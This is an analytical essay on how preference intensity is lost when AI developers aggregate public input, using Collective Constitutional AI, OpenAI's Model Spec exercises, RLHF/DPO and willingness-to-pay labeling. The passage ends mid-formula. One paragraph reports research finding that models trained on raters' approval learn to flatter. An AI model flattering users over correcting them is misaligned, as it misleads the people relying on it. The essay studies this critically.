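# Aligning AI to collective preferences when expressing a preference costs nothing

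## What preference intensity is and why it matters for collective decisions

Preference intensity is how much a person cares which option a group chooses, as distinct from which option they favour. Ordinary ballots do not record it, so a voter who would be mildly pleased by a result counts the same as one who would lose her livelihood because of it. This matters for AI because developers and governments now ask the public how AI models should behave and must turn the answers into one set of rules.

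Suppose a developer asks 100 people whether its model should answer questions about the private lives of people who are not public figures, such as where a neighbour used to live or who her first husband was. Fifty-one slightly prefer that the model answer, because it would occasionally be useful. The other 49 strongly object, some because they do not want a former partner to contact them. Suppose also that answering benefits each of the 51 by 1 unit and harms each of the 49 by 5 units. Under a majority vote, the model would answer, even though this would produce 51 units of benefit and 245 units of harm. Refusing is therefore the utilitarian choice, the option with the largest total benefit when each person's gain or loss is counted in full.

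In a vote this close, the totals favour refusing as soon as the objectors care on average 1.05 times as much as the others, far less than the factor of five in the example. If the split were 90 to 10, the 10 would have to care more than nine times as much. So leaving out intensity matters most in close votes and is fairly safe when the majority is large.

### Terms

A preference ranks options, and its intensity is how much the person cares about getting the option they rank higher. In *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory*, Kendall and Carey (1968) imagine two couples deciding after dinner whether to play bridge, see a film, listen to chamber music or sit and chat. Three of them have a preference but don't much care. Mr Smith, who is tired and has had chamber music on all afternoon, wants to chat and would do anything else only grudgingly.

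Ordinal data record which option a person prefers, and cardinal data also record by how much. A child who ranks three ice creams as vanilla, lemon, liquorice has supplied ordinal data. We can find out whether lemon is closer to the top or the bottom of her list by offering her a choice between lemon for certain and a coin toss between vanilla and liquorice. Let U stand for utility, which is how good an outcome is for somebody. If she takes the lemon, then U(lemon) > ½U(vanilla) + ½U(liquorice), which rearranges to U(lemon) − U(liquorice) > U(vanilla) − U(lemon), so lemon is closer to vanilla. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist John Harsanyi (2008) uses gambles like this to tie differences in utility to choices that anyone can observe. He also reports an objection from Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls that such gambles only measure how people feel about gambling, since a cautious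 child might take the lemon even if she liked it only slightly more than liquorice.

Collective alignment means shaping an AI system's behaviour according to the preferences of a public, not only those of its developer. A town library does this on a small scale when it asks its readers which questions its help-desk chatbot should decline.

Three more terms describe how other people learn what a person cares about. Cheap talk is a statement that takes the same effort or money, usually none, whether or not it is true, as when a diner tells the waiter she is starving. A costly signal is an action that informs observers because only some of the people who could take it would find it worthwhile. Fans who sleep on the pavement outside a box office show the promoter how much they want tickets, because people who only quite like the band stay home. The night on the pavement is a participation cost,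 which is the time, money, skill or trouble a person spends to make a preference known. Letters to officials have traditionally carried such a cost. Economists have proved that, under certain conditions, an election in which voting is costly produces the utilitarian choice.

### Why intensity is hard to observe

Hill (2022), in *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action*, argues that politicians cannot rely on asking voters how intense their preferences are. Voters may not know, and they may have no incentive to answer accurately if policy depends on their answers.

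Suppose the 49 objectors among the 100 people actually care only as much as the other 51, 1 unit each. If everyone is honest, the totals are 51 to 49 and the model answers. If the objectors each claim 10, the totals are 51 to 490 and they get their way. But the 51 can do the same, which makes the totals 510 to 490, and the majority wins again. When people answer strategically, a scale from 1 to 10 adds nothing to a plain vote if claiming a 10 is as easy as claiming a 1. In 1968, Kendall and Carey doubted that polls offering "strongly" and "mildly" measured intensity in a way a political system could use.

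Honesty would not be enough either. Everyone compares how much different people would enjoy something, as in Harsanyi's example of deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. Adding up benefits requires such comparisons, because the benefits must all be in the same unit, but nobody has direct access to another person's feelings. If one member of the 51 had all her utilities multiplied by a thousand, her rankings and her answer to every coin toss would stay the same, so none of her choices would reveal the change. Yet she alone would now outweigh all 49 objectors in the group total. William Stanley Jevons described this possibility in the nineteenth century, and in 1932 Lionel Robbins concluded that there was no way to compare two people's satisfactions, a view most economists came to share.

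Harsanyi thinks they exaggerated. People do misjudge one another, especially across cultures, but a mistaken judgement can still be meaningful. He considers the comparisons manageable for ordinary pleasures and misfortunes. He doubts them only in cases such as the admirers of some very esoteric art, who may be enjoying it enormously or deceiving themselves.

The philosopher Christian List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, concedes more to the sceptics. He accepts that even unrealistically rich evidence about choices, facial expressions or brain activity would fit several incompatible comparisons of people's utility, but he argues that comparison is still possible, as translation is. On W. V. Quine's account, a speaker's behaviour also fits several incompatible translations, and long-standing conventions settle which one people use. A community can similarly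 posit a fixed link between utility and something observable, or decide that certain states of affairs matter equally for everyone. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, examined several recent models that try to compare the strength of preferences without such a step, and found that they still do not allow comparisons between people.

List's position seems right, but it has the awkward consequence that anyone who adds up preference intensities has chosen a unit that the evidence doesn't determine.

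### Money, time and equal budgets

The usual measure of preference intensity is willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up for an outcome. It is "stated" when someone only asks for the amount and "paid" when someone collects it. Using it to measure intensity assumes that a dollar matters equally to everyone. Suppose a rule is worth 10 units to each of two people, but an extra dollar is worth 1 unit to the poorer person and 0.1 units to the richer one. The poorer person will pay up to $10 for the rule, and the richer person will pay up to $100.

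Time is a less fair measure of preference intensity than it seems. Everyone has 24 hours in a day, but an hour of effort is a smaller sacrifice for a retired person with free afternoons than for a nurse with two jobs. Skill also matters, since a letter that takes a lawyer twenty minutes can take somebody writing in a second language a whole evening.

The remaining option is to give every person the same budget of points and see how they divide it. Casella and Sanchez, in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, asked 647 Californians to divide 100 points among four ballot propositions according to how important each was to them. They judged a voting rule by adding up the points of everyone on the winning side of each proposition. The budget discourages exaggeration, because giving more points to one proposition leaves fewer for the others. Quadratic voting, in which casting x votes on an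 issue uses x squared credits, builds on the same idea.

Giving everyone an equal budget assumes that they all care equally about the list as a whole. If one person's true intensities on the four propositions are 40, 5, 3 and 2, and another's are a tenth of that, both will hand in 80, 10, 6 and 4. Casella and Sanchez note that their points have meaning only relative to the four initiatives on the list. If the list holds a single question, people have nothing to trade it against, so everyone puts all 100 points on it and the result is again a headcount. A developer that wants to use budgets therefore has to ask about several behaviours together, and its choice of behaviours affects what the points mean.

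For decisions about AI behaviour, the equal budget is probably the easiest of these units to defend in public, because it treats participants alike. But choosing it is a judgement about fairness, and it gives too little weight to people who care more about everything on the list.

### Should intensity count at all?

The political scientist Robert Dahl put this question at the centre of *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), calling it the "intensity problem". In Casella and Sanchez's summary, Dahl argued that an intense minority should be able to prevail over an indifferent majority, for both ethical and practical reasons, but only if the minority really is intense and the majority really is indifferent. He saw no realistic way to arrange this, partly because nobody can observe how intense a preference is. On the practical side, Hill recalls that Dahl traced the American Civil War to intense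 preferences about what should happen in the western lands.

One argument for counting intensity is that it can raise total welfare. Hill's model has three voters, two of whom favour the same policy. Each voter cares either 1 unit or some amount above 2. When only the lone dissenter cares intensely, giving her the policy she prefers raises the total, because she gains more than 2 units and the other two lose 1 each. Hill acknowledges that those two are still worse off. The argument will not persuade someone who rejects adding up gains and losses across people.

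In *Voting Squared* (2015), Eric Posner and Glen Weyl trace the tyranny of the majority to equal votes, which give no extra weight to people with stronger interests in the outcome. They regard traditional remedies, such as supermajority rules and judicially protected rights, as clumsy and prone to causing gridlock or corruption. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) goes further and proposes that power in any decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. They prove that if each person's vote on a pair of options is weighted by how much the choice affects her interests, and everyone votes according to those interests, majority rule ranks the options by total benefit, because the side with more weight is the side with more to gain. The theorem also allows extra priority for the worst off. They argue that a vote is still needed even when all the stakes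 are known, because knowing how much a decision matters to people doesn't reveal which option they favor. For example, an official can know that a new road matters greatly to the people beside it without knowing whether they want it.

The plainest objection to weighing intensity is that democracy means an equal say. *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making* reports that political theorists widely take equal weight for each person's opinion to be democracy's defining feature. Even so, the theorist Henry Mayo, whom Kendall and Carey quote, granted that it would offend common sense and fair play if a lukewarm 50 per cent plus one overruled a passionate 50 per cent minus one. He called the case's terms artificial, and by their account he thought it would not arise, except possibly with alienated or permanent minorities. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that equal power expresses equal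 respect when stakes are roughly equal, as in a general election. Where stakes are blatantly unequal, they think it disrespectful to make the people most concerned submit to the people least concerned. A middle way is to give everyone an equal budget, so that each person has the same total say and decides where to use it.

Another worry is that counting intensity rewards fanatics, or people who can work themselves into a passion. Kendall and Carey sympathise with Mr Smith, but they do not want intense preferences to win just because they are intense. Neither do Brighouse and Fleurbaey, which is why they speak of stakes and say that feeling strongly does not earn anybody extra power. But somebody then has to judge whose stakes are large. That may be feasible in the case of the 100 people, because people hiding from a violent former partner plainly have more to lose than the curious. For most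 questions about how a model should talk to strangers around the world, the developer would be guessing. Philosophers who favour weighted votes also disagree about the weights. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, reject Brighouse and Fleurbaey's criterion and defend another. A budget is a cruder way to deal with fanatics, since it caps what each of them can spend whether or not their passion is justified.

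Some preferences rest on mistakes. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, imagines a man with pneumonia who wants medicine B because he wrongly believes it works, when only medicine A would help him. Harsanyi would count only informed preferences, the ones the man would have if he knew the relevant facts and made full use of them. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, raise a similar problem for AI alignment. People who rate a model's answers tend to reward agreement over correction, so a model trained on their approval learns to flatter. They conclude that developers should not align AI to aggregated preferences. Instead, they want AI to meet fixed standards of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to accommodate differing values only where those standards are met.

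This is a good argument against letting preferences settle everything, but a weaker one against counting intensity, because misinformed preferences also distort a headcount. But strongly held mistakes do more harm when intensity counts. Harsanyi's remedy is hard to apply because, as he grants, nobody can observe informed preferences directly. Kazeev and Phan leave much legitimate disagreement above their floor, where a developer still has to decide whether 51 mild preferences outweigh 49 strong ones.

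If the 49 objected only because they despised the people who would be asking, Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give their objections no weight. They hold that stakes depend on a theory of justice, and that a person should decide matters affecting their own thoughts, movements or bodily integrity, however strongly the neighbours feel. Any method that adds up preferences seems to need some limits of this kind. Within those limits, the case for counting intensity looks strong wherever people's stakes differ a lot, provided that somebody can measure intensity.

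### What AI changes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey mention in passing that equal votes sometimes produce, by accident, the result that votes weighted in proportion to stakes would produce. If everyone in a high-stakes minority of 40 per cent votes, they beat a low-stakes majority of 60 per cent when more than a third of the majority don't bother to vote. This depends on voting taking effort, and AI assistants remove much of the effort from most other ways of expressing a preference.

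They do this in three ways that are easy to confuse. First, real people can take part with less effort. Somebody who would never have written to a regulator can ask an assistant for a letter and send it within a minute. Second, texts become longer and better, so ten well-organised pages with references are no longer evidence of days of work or of expertise. Third, an operator can invent a thousand people and send a different letter in each name.

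A reliable check that each participant is a real person taking part only once would solve the problem of invented people. Polished prose mostly misleads readers who treat polish as evidence, and they can stop doing so. It is harder to object to making participation easier for real people. A nurse with two jobs or a person writing in a second language may have cared intensely all along, but the effort once required kept them out. That effort also kept out people who did not care much, though, and their absence helped indicate how strongly people felt.

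Suppose that, for the same 100 people, writing to the developer takes an evening, which is worth it to the 49 who oppose answering but to hardly any of the 51 who favour it. The developer receives 49 letters against answering and perhaps two or three in favour. If everybody instead has an assistant that writes the letter without any effort on their part, the developer receives 51 letters in favour and 49 against. All the letters are sincere and come from real people, but the developer can no longer tell that refusing was the better choice.

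## How AI developers collect preferences and where intensity drops out

When AI developers want the public's view, they usually recruit a sample and ask everyone the same questions, rather than relying on people to write in. Taking part therefore requires about the same effort from someone who cares deeply as from someone who barely cares. Whether the developer learns anything about the intensity of preferences depends on what kind of answers people can give and how the developer processes them before training a model on them.

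### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles. During training, a model compares possible responses against these principles, and the training favours the responses that fit them better. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let members of the public write the list.

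"Collective Constitutional AI" recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. Each person had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, which reduced repeats and nonsense. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. Moderators then removed duplicates, abuse and requests that this kind of training can't satisfy, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", which left 275 statements.

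Intensity is lost as soon as participants vote, because each person can agree with a statement only once. One principle that came out of the exercise asks for responses that are accessible to people with disabilities. A blind woman who uses a chatbot to read her post can give it the same single vote as a man who thinks it sounds nice. The "pass" option at least separates out people with no view either way. Writing a statement takes more effort than voting on one, so several people independently writing the same thing might be a faint sign that it matters to them. But the researchers merged similar statements. This was sensible, since some participants had probably repeated an idea only because they hadn't seen the earlier version, and that shouldn't give the idea more weight.

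To choose among the statements, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus. Software sorts the participants into groups that vote alike, two groups in this case, and multiplies together the estimated share of each group that agrees:

GAC = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

A statement with 90 per cent support in both groups scores 0.81. One with 95 per cent support in a large group and 40 per cent in a small one scores 0.38, even though most participants favour it. The researchers selected statements from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off score at 0.723.

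Huang and colleagues present this score as a protection against the tyranny of the majority. It partly substitutes for a measure of intensity, because a minority that votes together can block a statement. But it depends on how many people in a group disagree, not on how much they mind. In the example of the 100 people deciding whether a model should answer questions about private individuals, the 49 objectors might form their own group and all vote against answering. The score would then be close to zero whether each of them stood to lose 5 units or a tenth of a unit. If instead a tenth of each group objects, and all of them are hiding from violent former partners, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the statement goes into the constitution. The second case is more worrying, since people with a great deal at stake in one question may have nothing else in common and so never form a group.

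Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions: one used the public's and the other used Anthropic's own. About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's put more weight on impartiality and accessibility, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. The two models performed almost identically on tests of general knowledge (72.3 and 72.4 per cent) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 per cent), and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer. So public input can shape a working model without making it less capable. It is less clear how faithfully the model follows the public's principles, because Huang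 and colleagues had no direct way to measure this.

The constitution also has no rule for which principle takes priority when two conflict. For example, making a response more thorough can make it harder to understand. The researchers left such trade-offs to the model. They mention that principles with higher consensus scores could be given more weight in training, but then a principle that everyone mildly likes would outrank one that most people consider essential.

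This may not have mattered much in practice for most of the statements. The median statement had a polarisation score of 0.25, where 0 means that everyone voted the same way and 1 means an even split. If nobody passes, a score of 0.25 corresponds to a vote of 87.5% to 12.5%, and the losing side would have to care more than seven times as much for the headcount to give the wrong result. The format is riskier for contested statements.

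### OpenAI's rankings and ratings

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a larger exercise in some respects, with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Its subject was the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. Without reading the Spec, participants ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 invented chatbot requests on matters where values differ, and they explained their choices. OpenAI had generated three of the replies to reflect different opinions about the best answer, and the fourth came from its model GPT-4o.

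To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI instructed a reasoning model to rank the same replies according to the Spec. On average, people agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Ranking four replies provides more information than a single vote, but it is still ordinal. Somebody who ranks them A, B, C, D may find all four acceptable, or may accept A and strongly object to the rest. The 80 per cent figure has the same weakness, since the remaining 20 per cent could consist of quibbles about tone or of the replies that upset participants most.

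The written explanations could have filled part of this gap, and OpenAI used them in two processes. The first was automated. A reasoning model analysed the rankings and explanations where people and the Spec disagreed, proposed amendments, and kept those that brought the Spec closer to participants' rankings. An amendment that fixed ten trivial mismatches would therefore beat one that fixed a single serious mismatch. In the second, a researcher read the responses, drafted amendments, and had a model check whether participants' explanations supported each one. A human reader can notice that somebody is alarmed. For one conversation, this process led to the inference that participants would want the model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated process missed. But OpenAI notes that the second process becomes impractical as the number of participants grows.

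OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals against safety policy, product plans and risks that participants could not have seen from single conversations. OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals were what they had meant.

The same participants had also supplied cardinal data, which *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published five months later. After ranking the replies to a request, each person rated six criteria for a good reply on a scale from −10 to 10 and could add criteria of their own. A positive number meant "do this", a negative one meant "avoid this", and the size showed how much the person cared. For example, one request came from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without being sued, and one criterion was that the reply should warn about the legal penalties.

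This is the only format among these exercises that records intensity directly. Hitzig and colleagues built two sets of criteria from the ratings. In the full set, a criterion's weight is its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If the 100 people in the earlier example rated the criterion "answers questions about private individuals", with 51 giving it +1 and 49 giving it −5, the average would be (51 − 245) / 100 = −1.94. The criterion would count in favor of not answering, which is the utilitarian choice. The fourth root matters because participants' own additions were never shown to anyone else. A criterion that 16 people rated gets twice the weight of one with the same average that only its author rated.

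The core set keeps up to four of the highest-rated criteria that are compatible with one another and weights them equally. Intensity therefore helps decide which criteria are included, but not how much each one counts. Once included, a criterion with an average rating of 9 has the same effect as one with an average rating of 4.

In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new replies to 140 of the requests. With either the full set or the core set, people preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60 per cent of the time. When the researchers combined everybody's rankings into one order for each request, the full set predicted 75 per cent of the paired comparisons and the core set 76 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. These similar results don't establish that the weights add nothing, because the test compared the scores with rankings, which don't record intensity. A method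 that correctly put one person's grave objection above two people's mild approval would have done worse on this test.

### Public input and the October 2026 Model Spec

These exercises advise OpenAI but do not bind it. When OpenAI published the second version of the Spec, it wrote that it wanted to consider much broader public input in future and had been running pilot studies with around 1,000 people. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and a group drawn from across its departments approves the final text. The public's views reach these people through feedback forms, published criticism and collective alignment research.

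On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that these values help models exercise judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI still writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which developers and users direct the models, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found the new text similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He also found that the Spec is still the only source of "root-level" instructions, which nobody using the model can override. In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI had said that it was less likely to adopt public proposals the higher they reached in the hierarchy of instructions.

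Even when a format records intensity, someone at OpenAI decides how much it should count. Feedback forms and published criticism come from people who chose to write, and the staff who read them have to judge how much each writer cares.

### Training on pairwise comparisons

Surveys and constitutions supply part of the preference data behind an AI model. Much of the rest comes from people who compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, labelers make many such choices. The developer then fits a "reward model", a program that scores responses, so that chosen responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. Finally, the developer trains the AI model to produce responses with high scores. A common shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the AI model directly on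 the choices.

Both methods usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that links scores to choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the probability that a labeler picks B is

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(A) − r(B)))

When the scores are equal, the probability that a person chooses B is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if B is one point ahead, 88 per cent if two points ahead and 99 per cent if about 4.6 points ahead. Training uses the formula in reverse to infer how much better B is from how often people choose it.

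Whitfill and Slocum (2025) illustrate the problem in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* with two pairs of responses. In one pair, the responses are identical except that the first contains an obvious spelling mistake. In the other, the first response gives dangerously wrong medical advice and the second gives correct advice. Nearly everyone picks the second response in both pairs. If 99 per cent do, the formula puts the gap at 4.6 points in each case, so fixing the spelling counts as much as fixing the medical advice.

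The formula has some basis, because people choose less consistently when two options are nearly as good as each other, so the frequency of their choices carries some information about the size of the difference. But frequency mostly measures how easy the difference is to see and agree on, and even a minor difference, such as a spelling mistake, can be very easy to see. Real datasets also tend to contain only one comparison of any given pair, as Whitfill and Slocum point out, so there is no frequency to measure, and the reward model has to estimate it from similar pairs.

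The difficulty grows when labelers disagree because they want different things. If 51 out of 100 people prefer that a model answer questions about private individuals, the Bradley-Terry gap is ln(51/49), or 0.04 points in favour of answering. The gap is the same whether the 49 objectors care a little or a lot. Further training can then magnify it. A model that starts equally likely to answer or refuse would answer 51 per cent of the time after gentle training towards the higher score, but 98 per cent of the time if training pushed a hundred times harder.

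With more than two responses, Bradley-Terry training resembles an old voting rule, the Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews a proof that, with unlimited data and a separate score for every response, this training ranks responses by their Borda count. A response's Borda count here is the chance that a random person prefers it to a random alternative.

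Suppose a model could give out a neighbour's old address, suggest asking a mutual acquaintance, or refuse. Fifty-one per cent of people rank the replies in that order. The other 49 per cent put the acquaintance first, refusing second and the address last. Each reply's score is its average share of support against the other two. Giving the address gets 51 per cent against each alternative, so it scores 0.51. Suggesting the acquaintance gets 49 per cent against the address and 100 per cent against refusing, so it scores 0.745 and wins. It wins because the objectors ranked the address last, and a low rank is a rough substitute for a strong objection. But rankings don't record how strongly people object, so the result would be the same if the objectors hardly minded. If the labelers had never seen the reply about the acquaintance, giving out the address would have won.

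Halpern and colleagues note that many developers first reduce the labelers' choices to the majority's answer and treat dissent as noise. A 51–49 split then looks the same as a unanimous vote.

Even with only two responses, a better algorithm generally can't recover intensity from the same comparisons. A population in which nobody cares and everyone picks at random produces a 50–50 split, and so does one in which half the people passionately want each response. If each person chooses only once, the data from the two populations are the same. A second choice from each person would help distinguish them, because people who pick at random will often contradict themselves, while people with strong preferences will not. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell such populations apart, under some conditions on how preferences vary. The work they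 cite also shows that asking people to pick the best of three responses can reveal much more than pairs do.

The possible losses are large in theory. Researchers measure them by "distortion", the best total benefit a model could have achieved divided by the total it did achieve, in the worst case that fits the data. Suppose everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and η measures how reliably people pick the response they prefer. Halpern and colleagues report that when η is large, the worst-case distortion of the standard method is at least about η, and that no method with one comparison per person can guarantee distortion below about η/2. More reliable choices make the problem worse because people's occasional slips show that two options were close, while someone who always picks their favourite reveals nothing about how much they prefer it.

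### Asking labelers how much an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum prove that the problem remains even when there is only one person to please. Their argument goes like this.

1. Take two models that differ on two prompts. The first model does better on a medical question, and the second does better on spelling.
2. Imagine two possible developers. Both agree about which response is better on each prompt, but one cares more about the medical question and so prefers the first model, and the other cares more about spelling and prefers the second.
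3. Asked to compare responses prompt by prompt, the two developers give exactly the same answers, so they produce the same dataset.
4. An algorithm that sees only this dataset must choose the same model for both of them, and it will be wrong for one.

Therefore, no algorithm can always find the preferred model from ordinal data, however many comparisons it has. The proof doesn't show how often algorithms fail to find it, but training does make trade-offs of this kind. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 examples during a run of DPO, performance on 27 per cent of them was worse at the end than at the start, and the ordinal data didn't show whether those were the ones worth sacrificing.

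Their remedy is to ask for willingness to pay. Five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, compared more than 25,000 pairs of responses. For each pair, they chose the better response and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. Some labels measured this amount relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in dollars. For a question about data structures, getting a proper explanation instead of an error message scored 6.34, which was a high amount. Getting a slightly more formal and informative explanation of "nuclear family" scored 0.13. The labelers estimated that adding an amount made each judgement take 6 to 10 per cent longer.

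A model trained on these amounts predicted the amounts in new cases with 55.92 per cent less squared error than a model trained on the choices alone. This is good evidence that the amounts follow a pattern, but weaker evidence that they measure how much people care, because the first model was tested on the same kind of answer it was trained on. Labelers agreed about 67 per cent of the time on a small set of pairs that several of them judged.

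The researchers then tested whether using the amounts leads to better models. In the most direct test, labelers compared two models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a person to say which model they preferred overall. A version of DPO that used the stated amounts picked the preferred model in 90 per cent of 401 cases, compared with 83 per cent for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the new version was right 92 per cent of the time and ordinary DPO 33 per cent. In a second test, which used simulated preferences of known strength, the new method achieved a 50 per cent higher average reward.

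The results with real labels and full training were more modest. The researchers trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on the 25,000 judgements:

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | With stated amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, where the difference is one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, where the difference is one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
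| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The new method was right about as often as the old one overall. It was right more often where labelers had said it mattered and somewhat less accurate on style, which is what we would hope for from a measure of intensity. Its Arena-Hard result was 55 per cent higher than the old method's, but the gain was only about two percentage points, and both models lost nearly every time.

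One reason to be careful about applying this to the public is that the paper optimises a single preference, the developer's. Whitfill and Slocum say they are not aggregating preferences across people. Their amounts show that the person choosing cares more about a medical error than a spelling mistake, which is a comparison within one person's values. When they pool five labelers, they divide each labeler's amounts by that labeler's own standard deviation, a measure of how widely the amounts vary, so a labeler who states amounts ten times as large as everyone else's gets no extra influence. This is sensible if the labelers are standing in for one developer, but it removes any evidence that one of them really cares ten times as much, just as an equal budget of points would.

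The second is that the labelers, who earned about $15 an hour on average, only stated amounts and never paid them. Whitfill and Slocum defend this by citing earlier research that found no major difference between stated and paid amounts in most studies. That may well hold for these labelers, who had no stake in the result. How well a chatbot explains data structures makes no difference to a freelancer paid by the hour, and the bonuses rewarded agreement with other labelers, so the safest course was to state an amount that seemed reasonable.

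But if the developer asks the 49 objectors what they would pay for the model to refuse questions about private individuals, a woman hiding from her former husband might truthfully say $5,000. A man who finds such questions a bit rude can also say $5,000, because a higher number makes the rule he wants more likely and he won't have to pay. Dividing each person's answers by their standard deviation would cancel the effect of multiplying them all by ten, but he could still misreport which of them matter most to him. Some procedures are strategyproof, meaning that nobody gains by misreporting, but averaging stated amounts is not, and neither is OpenAI's scale from −10 to 10. People in a research study probably use the scale fairly honestly if they don't have an AI answer for them, but they would have more reason to exaggerate if the ratings automatically became rules.

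### Inferring strength from ordinary comparisons

Another approach keeps the simple choices and estimates their strength statistically. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) does this through β, the number in ordinary DPO that sets how closely people's choices follow the difference between two responses. When β is high, even a small difference produces near-unanimous choices, and when it is low, people often pick the worse response. DPO uses the same β for every comparison, but MixDPO assumes that β varies and estimates its spread from the data, using either a log-normal or a gamma distribution.

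The researchers tested this on PRISM, a dataset of choices by more than 1,500 people that was designed to capture differences in values. They compared the trained models with a version without preference training, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. With one small model, ordinary DPO won 51.1 per cent of these comparisons, while MixDPO won 59.6 per cent with the log-normal curve and 62.3 per cent with the gamma. But on an older Anthropic dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, the gamma version won 58.2 per cent, compared with 69.3 per cent for ordinary DPO. With a second model, it won 54.9 per cent, compared with 71.6 per cent. The log-normal version was slightly better than DPO in both cases, so it looks like the safer choice.

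MixDPO can show that some datasets contain more varied preferences than others. The estimated spread of β shrank quickly on the Anthropic data and stayed wider on PRISM. MixDPO is less useful for finding out who cares most, because it learns one distribution for the whole dataset and uses no reports of how strongly anyone felt about a particular choice. A low β could mean that people were indifferent, tired or confused by the question. And since the data consist entirely of ordinary comparisons, Whitfill and Slocum's proof implies that MixDPO cannot distinguish between two people who make the same choices but care about different ones.

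### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Sometimes the public tells a developer its preferences without being asked. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o and protested online, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o the following month, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. People protested again, but OpenAI went ahead and withdrew it.

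The 0.1 per cent figure measures how many people used the model on a typical day, not how much they would miss it. If it was a share of all users, it also underestimated how many would have liked to use the model, since people without a subscription could not select it.

The protests were unreliable evidence of how strongly users wanted GPT-4o back, because users could ask GPT-4o to write their appeals. A devoted user and a mildly disappointed one could send similarly moving letters. A cancelled subscription would have been better evidence, because the user has to give something up.

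## How the cost of taking part reveals intensity

When a user cancels a subscription because OpenAI withdrew a model, OpenAI learns that the user probably cared a lot about it, since people who only slightly miss the model will mostly keep paying. Votes, letters and protests can also show how strongly people feel, as long as they take some effort. How well they show this depends on who finds the effort worthwhile.

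### The participation rule

Let v be how much a person would gain if her side won, and c what it would cost her to take part. Let P be the pivotal probability, the chance that one more vote or letter changes the decision. If she cares only about the result, her expected gain from taking part is v × P, so she takes part when

v × P > c

Of the 100 people deciding whether a model should answer questions about private individuals, the 51 supporters would each gain 1 unit if it answered, and the 49 objectors would each lose 5. Suppose a letter has a one in ten chance of changing the developer's mind. An objector then writes if the trouble of writing is less than half a unit to her, and a supporter writes only if it is less than a tenth of a unit to him. If that trouble ranges evenly from 0 to 1 unit in both groups, half the objectors and a tenth of the supporters write. The developer receives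 about 25 letters against answering and 5 in favour, which is close to the ratio of total harm (245 units) to total benefit (51 units).

The developer can't tell from any single letter how much its writer cares, since a supporter with a free evening may write too. It learns about intensity from how many people on each side write. A higher v always raises the highest cost a person will accept, so turnout rises with intensity. It rises in exact proportion only when costs are evenly spread, as they are here.

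### Why voluntary voting can favour the utilitarian choice

In an election, the pivotal probability depends on how many other people vote. Almost everyone would want to vote if nobody else did, since a single vote would decide the result, but few would bother if everybody else voted, because one more vote would hardly ever matter. Turnout settles in between, at an equilibrium where each person's decision makes sense given what the others do.

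Krishna and Morgan (2012), in *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, work out this equilibrium for two candidates, A and B. Each voter knows her own preference, intensity and cost, but has only a general idea of other people's. When the law compels everyone to vote, a lukewarm majority beats a passionate minority. When voting is voluntary and costs have an even spread, the expected votes satisfy

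votes for A / votes for B = (total benefit of A / total benefit of B) × (P for A / P for B)

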